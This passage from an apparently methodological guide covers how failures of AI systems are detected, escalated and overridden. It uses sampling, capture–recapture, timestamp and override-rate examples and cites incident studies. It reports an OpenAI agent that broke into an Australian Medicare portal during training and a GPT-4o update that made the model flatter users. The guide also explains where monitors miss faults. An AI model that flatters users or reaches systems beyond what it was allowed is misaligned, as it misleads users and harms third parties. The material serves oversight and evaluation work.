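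A row without a "yes" is a gap, and each column shows the coverage the operator would lose if that check stopped working. Every "yes" is an assumption until someone deliberately introduces the fault and confirms that an alert reaches a person. The share of rows with a "yes" also doesn't measure the share of failures that would be caught. Alerts for five of six kinds of failure may cover far less than 83% of what goes wrong, because the sixth kind may be the most common. The matrix's main weakness is that it includes only failures that somebody has thought of, so the operator should add a row after every incident that no alert caught.

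*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, gives some idea of how often people find what monitors miss. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. A badly chosen threshold usually raises one of these figures and lowers the other, but both were higher for generative AI services, which suggests that the monitors were poorly suited to them. Chen and colleagues note that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, and that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

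In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Automatic alerts came before any customer report in 115 of them (74%). The error codes they list also add up to 156, so every incident in the study produced an error. The 74% therefore doesn't measure how often alerts catch wrong answers that arrive without one.

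### Services with little traffic

A fault can also go unseen because few people use the service. One monitor that Chen and colleagues reproduce raises an incident when more than 4% of requests fail over 60 minutes. For a service with 10,000 requests an hour, more than 400 failures is a clear signal. A translation service for a small language might get only five requests an hour, so a single stray error is a 20% failure rate and sets off the alarm. If engineers prevent these false alarms by requiring at least 20 failures an hour, the alarm can never fire for this service, even when every request fails.

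Counting failures over the last 200 requests instead of the last hour would help, but at five requests an hour it takes 40 hours to collect them. Test requests every few minutes, with known correct answers, would find a complete breakdown much sooner. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend thresholds that adapt to the amount of traffic. They attribute only about one of their 156 incidents to low traffic, but this probably understates the problem, because they left out lower-severity incidents and a fault that affects a handful of users is unlikely to be rated severe.

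### How many hospitals monitor their models

A widely repeated figure is that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a share of "a national sample of U.S. hospitals". The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey.

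The survey's questions about evaluation went only to hospitals that used machine learning or other predictive models in their electronic records, so the 58.1% is a share of those hospitals. About three-quarters of all hospitals had such models, and the rest had none to monitor. Roughly 44% of all hospitals therefore had models and reported monitoring them.

The survey asked hospitals with models what share of those models they had evaluated, and the 58% are those that answered "all" or "most". Another 20% answered "some" or "few", 18% did not know, and only a few per cent said "none", so the other 42% should not be read as hospitals that did no monitoring. The large share that did not know is itself a finding. The share unsure who had developed their models also rose, from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and a hospital that doesn't know the developer will struggle to report a fault to it.

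Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored lacked continuous drift detection. The survey's question on evaluation did not cover drift, so the claim needs another source. A hospital's chief information officer usually answered the survey, and "monitoring" could mean a weekly review or a single check in the first month.

### Sampling the cases that no one flagged

An evaluator who has a list of all cases can estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose doctors at a hospital use an AI scribe, and a separate program flags notes that may contain invented statements. In one month the program leaves 10,000 notes unflagged. Staff draw 500 of them at random, compare each with the recording of the appointment and find serious errors in 5. That rate of 1% suggests about 100 such notes among the 10,000. The 95% interval is wide, from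 roughly 33 to 232, because 5 is a small count and another random sample could easily have contained 2 or 9.

The hospital can also use this estimate to calculate the program's sensitivity. If the program correctly flagged 150 notes with serious errors that month, it caught 150 out of about 250, or 60%. Given the interval, the sensitivity could be from 39% to 82%. That range is wide, but without the sample the hospital would have had no estimate.

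The method assumes that the sample is random, not just the notes that are easiest to retrieve, and that reviewers catch every error in it. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors, the 5 they found imply that the sample contains about 6, and the estimate rises to 125. Mixing in a few notes with known errors would show what share of errors the reviewers catch.

Finding no errors in a sample does not prove that there are none elsewhere. If all 500 sampled notes had been correct, up to about 60 of the 10,000 could still have contained serious errors, because the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

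When misses are rare, sampling more heavily where they are likely is more efficient. Suppose 1,000 of the notes scored just below the program's threshold and 9,000 scored well below it. Staff check 250 from each group and find 15 errors in the first and 1 in the second. Scaling up each group separately gives estimates of 60 and 36 errors, a total of 96. Pooling the samples would give 16 errors in 500 notes, or an estimate of 320 in all 10,000, which is far too high because the first group makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the notes.

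### Capture–recapture

A company that wants to know how many faults its service had last quarter can't draw a random sample of them, because it has no list that includes the ones it missed. Capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, can estimate the total from the overlap between two independent ways of finding faults.

Suppose monitors found 60 faults, customer complaints revealed 40, and 12 appear in both sets. Complaints picked up 12 of the monitors' 60 faults, or 20%. If complaints pick up 20% of all faults, the 40 they revealed must be a fifth of the total, which is therefore 200:

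estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The company knows about 88 different faults (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 went unnoticed. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap is small. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives 191 faults in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265.

This calculation assumes that both channels cover the same period and service and that staff match the reports correctly. If staff overlook 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. The calculation also assumes that, within at least one channel, every fault has the same chance of discovery. Above all, it assumes that a fault found by one channel is as likely to turn up in the other as a fault the first channel missed.

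The last assumption usually fails because some faults are obvious to everyone. Suppose there are 300 faults, 100 obvious and 200 subtle. Monitors find half of the obvious faults and 5% of the subtle ones, or 60 in total. Complaints reveal 30% of the obvious faults and 5% of the subtle ones, or 40 in total. The expected overlap is 15 obvious faults and half a subtle one, so the formula gives about 155, roughly half the true number. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither channel could find, such as an invented sentence that nobody reads.

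Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If engineers fix a fault as soon as a monitor reports it, customers have no time to complain, and the overlap shrinks. Incident software can have the same effect if it records only who reported a fault first. The published figures from both Microsoft studies assign each incident to one channel, so they lack the overlap data needed to apply the method.

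Sampling is better wherever a list of cases exists, because the evaluator controls the random selection. Capture–recapture is more useful as a warning. When the main problem is that both channels detect the same obvious faults, the estimate is probably too low, so an estimate of 200 against 88 known faults is good reason to look for more. A third channel, such as a staff survey, would help show how strongly the first two depend on each other.

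### Who falls into the gaps

An average can hide a system's poor performance for one group. KATE, a program that assigns an urgency level to emergency patients, was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children, according to Conteh and colleagues. At a hospital that treats mostly adults, the lower accuracy for children would have little effect on the overall figure.

Random samples have the same weakness. If 5% of the 10,000 unflagged notes come from appointments in Spanish, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 of them. Even if all 25 are correct, the error rate in Spanish notes could still be as high as 11%. Staff would need to sample the Spanish notes separately. If they checked 250 and found no errors, the upper limit would fall to about 1%.

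Monitoring is uneven between sites. Among hospitals that used predictive models in the 2024 hospital survey, 62% of those in a larger system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figures were 62% for urban hospitals and 51% for rural ones. The true differences may be larger, because small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to answer the survey. Huang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for any hospital that didn't respond because it had nobody to look after its models.

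The same hospitals also use AI less, so some of them have fewer failures to find. Among hospitals that do use it, a large urban one is more likely to detect a fault in a vendor's model than a small rural one running the same software. An evaluator who finds no incidents at the rural hospital should check who was looking for them before concluding that it is safer.

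## Response times and delayed escalation

Even after someone finds a failure, it can keep doing harm until a person who can stop it learns of it. Calculating a response time takes only a subtraction, but choosing which two times to compare is difficult.

### Six timestamps

Suppose an AI scribe starts leaving drug allergies out of medical notes after a software update. A full record of the failure has six timestamps.

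| Timestamp | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The failure begins | Monday 08:00: the vendor installs the update |
| Detection | A person or monitor recognises the failure | Tuesday 10:00: a doctor notices a missing allergy and reports it |
| Acknowledgement | Someone responsible for responding takes up the case | Tuesday 16:00: the vendor's support desk opens the report |
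| Escalation | The case reaches someone with authority to act | Wednesday 09:00: the support desk passes it to the engineer in charge of updates |
| Containment | The failure stops causing new harm | Wednesday 10:00: the engineer restores the old version |
| Recovery | The effects end | Friday 17:00: the clinic finishes correcting its notes |

In this example, the time to detect is 26 hours, and the time to mitigate, measured from onset to the end of the effects, is 105 hours. The escalation delay, measured from detection, is 23 hours.

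The vendor could truthfully claim to have fixed the fault in 1 hour (from escalation), 18 hours (from acknowledgement), 24 hours (from detection) or 50 hours (from onset). The one-hour figure fairly measures how quickly the engineer worked. To judge the risk to patients, an evaluator has to count from onset, because doctors had been relying on faulty notes since Monday morning.

Many teams measure response time from when a fault is detected because their software records that moment automatically, whereas someone usually has to work out later when the fault began. As a result, a fault that took a month to find and an hour to fix counts as one hour, and a team can weaken its monitoring without appearing slower. Legal reporting deadlines also leave out the time before detection, since they generally run from awareness or discovery.

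Response time also depends on which event ends the measurement. At Kenwood, reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, which is an excellent response time if measurement stops at the cancellation.

Detection is also ambiguous, because it can mean when the first complaint arrived or when someone recognised the fault, which may be much later if nobody follows up the complaint. An evaluator should record both times, because a long gap between them points to a different problem from a long wait for the first complaint.

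### Microsoft's high-severity incidents

Ranganathan and colleagues published some response times for Microsoft's language-model service. Their time to mitigate also starts at onset, but it ends when engineers restore the service. In the scribe example, it would be 50 hours, not 105.

Microsoft had rated all 156 incidents in the study severity 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 4. The researchers compiled the data by hand from incident records, written reviews and system logs, and checked the entries with engineers. Five engineers then sorted about 31 incidents each into four categories of root cause. To test consistency, the researchers drew 31 incidents at random and labelled them again. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00), which, given how common each category was, corresponds to matching labels for about 29 of the 31. This is strong agreement about causes, but the test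 did not cover the timestamps, of which onset is the most open to judgement.

The main result for response times is that the 75th percentile of time to mitigate, the value that a quarter of incidents exceed, rose from about 32 hours in April 2025 to about 49 in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual work, especially code fixes that engineers had to validate before release. Chance may also explain much of it. With about 52 incidents a month, the 95% interval for an estimated 75th percentile runs from roughly the 63rd to the 87th percentile of the underlying durations. Incident durations vary so much that this range could easily include both figures.

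In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), engineers took no action beyond monitoring, typically because the fault was temporary or the system was repairing itself. For those incidents, time to mitigate mostly measures how long the fault lasted rather than how quickly staff responded. The share of incidents that alerts caught before any customer report (74%) also needs careful interpretation, because an alert that fires an hour after onset still counts if no customer has reported the problem yet.

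The study concerns service failures much more than wrong answers. Going by the published percentages, invalid output was the root cause in only about five of the 156 incidents, and the examples are encoding and decoding errors, not fluent false statements. The figures also come from one company over three months, and outsiders can't check them because Microsoft can't share the raw data.

### Two failures that users noticed

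When a model's answers get worse but the service keeps running, determining whether there is a fault can take days or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of such a failure.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation, which reduced the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

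OpenAI therefore took its first containment measure within a day of recognizing the problem, but full recovery came about five days after the release began. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The longer account opens by dating the update to 25 April, the day the release finished, so a reader could take either that date or the start of the release as the onset.

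Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' approval. That approval was a poor guide here, because people may well give higher ratings to a model that flatters them. The people deciding on the launch had access to the testers' concern, so the problem was their decision, not slow escalation.

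Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | Onset | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Fix released on 4 September; rollout complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and by 18 September on Amazon's | 30, 42 or 44 days |
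| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 days; 17 or 18 days |

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, soon after the first fault, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks later.

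Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them to the change.

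The public record also gives different end dates. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from 9 September that lists the first issue as resolved, with an end date of 4 September. The postmortem puts the end of the rollout 12 to 14 days after 4 September. Anthropic's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the whole incident as resolved on 17 September. An evaluator should check whether "resolved" means that engineers had released a fix or that every user had received it.

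Duration alone is a poor guide to the harm the first fault did. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If traffic was steady and the share averaged 8% from 29 August to 4 September, those last six days would account for about 70% of the affected requests, although they were only a fifth of the 30 days.

OpenAI recognised its problem in about three days and Anthropic in about three weeks. OpenAI's change had reached all users within two days, while Anthropic's first fault initially affected less than 1% of requests. Large, sudden faults are easier to notice, so detection time depends on the fault as well as the monitoring. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI monitored its model better.

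### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* covers the report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.

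| Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
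| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency reports it to the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in the United States. Storing every timestamp in one time zone avoids the problem.

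Australia received no notice of the breach for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to tell the affected agency, Services Australia. The two delays need different remedies. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so live monitoring might have shortened the first delay. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have come to light without the email.

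Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Some delay can be reasonable, because recipients stop reading warnings from a company that sends many mistaken ones. But the vulnerability was still in the portal, and another intruder could have used it. A two-line notice in August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while OpenAI finished its analysis.

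The choice of channel added to the delay. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A daily check should limit the wait to about 24 hours, but this email waited 35 and a half, so either a check was late or staff overlooked the message. The email also described a "security vulnerability", which made it look like an ordinary technical tip.

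The earliest defensible date for OpenAI's escalation is 11 September. OpenAI might date it to 10 September, when it sent the email, but an escalation has to reach someone with the authority to act, and an unread message has not reached anyone. If that authority means the power to coordinate a national response, the date is 15 September or later.

OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company then alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That compares with 83 days for the earlier hack if the 48 hours began with the intrusion, or 29 days if they began when OpenAI discovered it. The faster alert is encouraging, but one case is weak evidence of how OpenAI will handle the next.

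### A case that never reached the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, without telling the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company confirmed press reports of this in a statement to a local radio station. OpenAI had considered a referral but decided that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its threshold for referral.

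UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case and that some urged managers to warn the authorities. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

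OpenAI detected the activity long before the attack, and the case reached people at the company who could have contacted the police but decided not to. An average escalation delay that covers only escalated cases would leave this one out, so a register should also record decisions not to escalate, with the reasons and the threshold that applied.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI found only after police named her. A log that recorded the date of the ban as the date of containment would have been wrong for eight months.

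The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for contacting the police, and the main objection is privacy. OpenAI says that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warns against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of law enforcement. People who fear a police visit may also stop describing violent thoughts to anyone, including someone who could help.

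Low base rates strengthen the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderators review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the moderators refer 100 users to the police, including 3 of the 10. With a lenient one, they refer 5,000, including 9. The lenient threshold leads them to refer six more attackers, but also about 4,900 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or roughly 800 for each extra attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what follows a referral, because a phone call from a trained crisis worker harms an innocent person much less than armed officers at the door.

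Tracy Vaillancourt, who researches youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision a missed opportunity but acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult. It is unclear what a referral would have achieved. Police already knew of the attacker's mental health problems. They had also removed guns from her home and later returned them.

OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and stronger procedures for conversations that show "an imminent and credible risk". The threshold it applied in 2025 had the same wording, so its staff could make the same decision again unless the company now interprets that wording more broadly.

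### Averages and open incidents

Most organisations summarise their response times as a mean, which a single long incident can dominate. Five incidents that lasted 1, 1, 2, 2 and 44 hours have a mean of 10 hours and a median of 2. Halving the four short incidents would lower the mean only to 9.4 hours, while shortening the long one to 24 hours would lower it to 6.

The median has the opposite weakness, because it would still be 2 hours if the long incident had lasted a month. That incident accounts for 88% of the total hours and probably for most of the harm. It is best to list every incident when there are only five, but an evaluator with hundreds can report the median, a high percentile, the total hours and the longest case.

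Incidents that are still open cause a different problem, because their final duration is unknown. If one has been open for 30 hours, its duration is at least 30 hours. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Leaving out open incidents makes a team look faster than it is, because slow incidents are the most likely to still be open. Treating the time so far as the final duration also understates how long incidents last.

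Suppose a team had ten incidents. It closed five, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 hours, and the others have been open for 5, 12, 30, 40 and 50 hours. The median of the closed incidents is 6 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, also takes account of the open ones. At each closure, the evaluator asks what share of the incidents known to have lasted that long stayed open, and multiplies the shares together:

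- At 2 hours, 9 of 10 stay open, which gives 90%.
- At 4 hours, 8 of 9 stay open, which gives 80%.
- At 6 hours, 6 of 7 stay open, which gives 69%. (The incident that has been open for only 5 hours no longer counts, because nobody knows whether it will last for 6.)
- At 8 hours, 5 of 6 stay open, which gives 57%.
- At 20 hours, 3 of 4 stay open, which gives 43%.

The estimated median is 20 hours, the first point at which less than half of the incidents are estimated to be still open. This is more than three times the median for closed incidents alone. The method assumes that the open incidents will close at the same rate as others that had been open as long. If the team has given up on the difficult ones, 20 hours is too low.

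Failures that nobody has discovered are not counted as open incidents. Until August 2026, the Medicare breach was missing from any average of OpenAI's detection times. The review that found it would have added a 54-day case and made the average worse, even though searching for old failures is an improvement. Evaluators should therefore report failures found by retrospective searches separately from those found by routine monitoring.

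### Why mean repair time rarely reveals improvement

Engineers often judge their progress by mean time to repair (MTTR). Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested whether this works in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Davidovič took incident durations from three internet companies and repeatedly drew two random sets from each company's data, one for "before" and one for "after". He shortened every incident in the "after" set by 10%, so every run contained a real improvement, and compared the two means.

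MTTR got worse in 38% of the runs for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, which had the most incidents. Teams that relied on it would often have concluded that a successful change had failed. Davidovič also tried other summaries, including the median, but they did not solve the problem.

Suppose each period has 86 incidents and the standard deviation of the durations is twice their mean, which is realistic when a few incidents last very long. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of about 2 × √(2/86), or 0.3 times the mean. A true 10% improvement is only a third of that, so in more than a third of comparisons the measured mean will show no improvement, purely by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, the team would need roughly 6,000 incidents in each period.

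The result applies to modest improvements. If a change halved every duration, the mean would fall in about 98% of comparisons with the same 86 incidents, but the team still couldn't estimate the size of the improvement precisely.

Measuring the one step that a change was meant to speed up is often more useful than measuring the whole incident. If Services Australia now checks its inbox every hour, it can record how long each message waits before someone opens it. That wait varies far less than the total length of an incident, so a few dozen messages would be enough to show whether the change had worked.

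### Does a faster response help?

Response times are worth measuring mainly if a faster response reduces harm. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. When TREWS flags a patient, a clinician can open the alert and confirm or dismiss it.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than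 among the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

The researchers did not assign patients to prompt or late confirmation at random, so the association may not be causal. Clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when sepsis is obvious, and those patients may be easier to treat than patients with several illnesses and unclear symptoms. A short-staffed ward may be slow to confirm alerts and to provide other care. Some patients may also die before anyone has had three hours to respond, which would add deaths to the late group. Bias in the other direction is also possible, since the sickest patients tend to get attention first. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, such as measures of severity, but could not adjust for how obvious the case looked to the doctor at the bedside.

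Confirmation also shows only that a clinician has acknowledged the alert. If a hospital sets a three-hour target for it, clinicians may confirm alerts sooner without giving antibiotics any sooner, and then there would be little reason to expect fewer deaths.

A randomised trial of reminders would give better evidence. When an alert has gone unanswered for 30 minutes, the software could randomly select whether to call the senior nurse. The hospital would then compare all the patients whose alerts triggered a call with all those whose alerts did not, regardless of who eventually answered. If the calls raised prompt confirmation from 60% to 80% and the full 3.3-point difference were causal, mortality would differ by only about 0.7 points, and the trial would need nearly 50,000 patients with sepsis in each group. Time to the first dose of antibiotics would be a more practical outcome, but it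 would not show how many lives faster treatment saved.

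## Override rates and how to interpret them

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations or actions that people reject, change or stop, is the usual evidence on how people treat a system's output. A clinician who dismisses a sepsis alert within a minute, for example, has overridden the system quickly but perhaps mistakenly. Managers can misread both low and high rates, because they tend to take a low rate as a sign that staff trust the system and a high one as a sign that it is useless.

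### What counts as an override

Suppose a program recommends doses for 1,000 prescriptions in a week. Doctors open 600 of the recommendations, record a decision on 400 and reject 60. The override rate is 6% of all recommendations, 10% of those opened and 15% of those with a recorded decision. A vendor could quote the 6% as proof that doctors agree with the program, although doctors never opened 400 of the recommendations.

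When an override rate is used to judge reviewers, the best denominator is usually the number of outputs they opened, because nobody can reject a recommendation they haven't seen. Counting only the outputs they acted on leaves out cases where a doctor read a recommendation and moved on without deciding anything. A rate based on all outputs mixes disagreement with neglect, so an evaluator who uses it should also report how many outputs people opened.

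For agents, the rate also depends on whether it is calculated per action or per session. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and its user stops it once, the user has interrupted 0.5% of actions and 100% of sessions.

A register should also separate four kinds of override:

- **Rejection:** a person discards the output, as when a doctor dismisses a recommended drug.
- **Modification:** a person keeps part of it, as when the doctor accepts the drug but halves the dose. The evaluator has to decide how large a change counts, since correcting a comma in an AI-drafted letter is hardly an override.
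- **Interruption:** a person stops an agent while it is working. Steps it has already taken may still need undoing.
- **Reversal on appeal:** someone with authority overturns a decision after it has taken effect, usually because the person affected objected.

Reports of reversals on appeal need to specify whether the rate is a share of appealed decisions or of all decisions. Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and officials reverse 120 of the refusals. That is 60% of appealed refusals but 1.2% of all refusals. The software's error rate could be between these figures or outside them, because many people with a good case never appeal and those who do are not typical.

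### Two teams with the same override rate

Two teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each team overrides 100, so both have an override rate of 10%.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Final errors | 40 | 180 |

When a recommendation is yes or no, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a correct one creates an error. Without any overrides, there would have been 100 errors. Team A's overrides reduced that number by 60, while Team B's increased it by 80. Team B would have made as many errors, on average, by rejecting every tenth recommendation without reading it.

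Two measures separate the teams. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that people override, and the *wrongful-rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that they override. Team A has a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful-rejection rate of 2.2% (20 of 900). For Team B, both are 10%. Together they give the number of final errors:

final errors = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate) + correct outputs × wrongful-rejection rate

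The formula implies that even good reviewers can add more errors than they remove when few recommendations are wrong. Suppose an update reduces the wrong recommendations from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, and Team A's two rates stay the same. The team now catches 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but rejects 22 of the 990 correct ones. That leaves 24 errors, 2 missed and 22 introduced, whereas accepting everything would have left 10. Team A's reviews reduce errors only when more than about 27 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong.

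This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If accepting a wrong recommendation can kill a patient and rejecting a correct one leads to an extra blood test, the team should carry on. The calculation also works only for yes-or-no outputs. A doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose, so the evaluator also has to check what people did instead.

### Measuring the two rates

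Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to find out is to have independent experts review a sample, which must include accepted outputs as well as overrides. For Team A, they could review all 100 overrides and a random 200 of the 900 accepted recommendations. If they found 4 wrong ones among the 200, they would estimate 18 among all 900, and a catch rate of 80 out of 98, or 82%. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 94%. At ten minutes a case, the review would take 50 hours of expert time. Experts who can see the original reviewer's decision and reasons may simply go along with them, so the evaluator should hide both.

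A faster method is to seed errors, which means inserting outputs known to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has long used a version of this, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. Evaluators can also insert outputs known to be correct and measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

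Invented seeded errors are often cruder than real ones, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Errors taken from past incidents are more realistic. Staff also read more carefully when they know that a test is under way. The greater risk is that a seeded error reaches a patient, so a second barrier must stop every seeded error before it takes effect. Without such a barrier, the evaluator can run the test on closed cases, though people may take less care when nothing is at stake.

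Following up outcomes is a third option, and it needs no expert panel if the organisation already records what happened. But it is slow, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that the recommendation was bad. The records also cover some decisions better than others. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer agrees, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Drug alerts

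The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning, but doctors, like users of AI systems, must decide whether to follow the advice.

Writers often say that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug alerts. The range comes from a literature review reprinted in van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review covers drug safety alerts of every kind, and only nine of its 17 publications gave figures. The 49% comes from a study of allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital (Abookire and colleagues, 2000), where the override rate for definite allergies rose from 49% to 73% over five years. The 96% is for medium-severity interaction alerts at Boston primary-care practices.

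The range also leaves out some lower figures from the same nine publications. Doctors at a hospital in Birmingham overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts, which van der Sijs mentions as an exception. The lowest rate for interaction alerts alone was 35%, in Montreal, but the software there put some interactions in a separate "toxicity" category, where the rate was 84%.

Newer reviews have not settled on a typical rate. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimated it at 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Chance explained almost none of the variation between studies in the 2024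 analysis, so its pooled figure averages very different hospitals and alert systems and is not a suitable target for any hospital.

The share of overrides that were right is more useful than the override rate itself. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 95%. Pairs of raters within a study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), but they applied the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were sound. Reviewers often accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, which it is only if somebody then monitors the patient.

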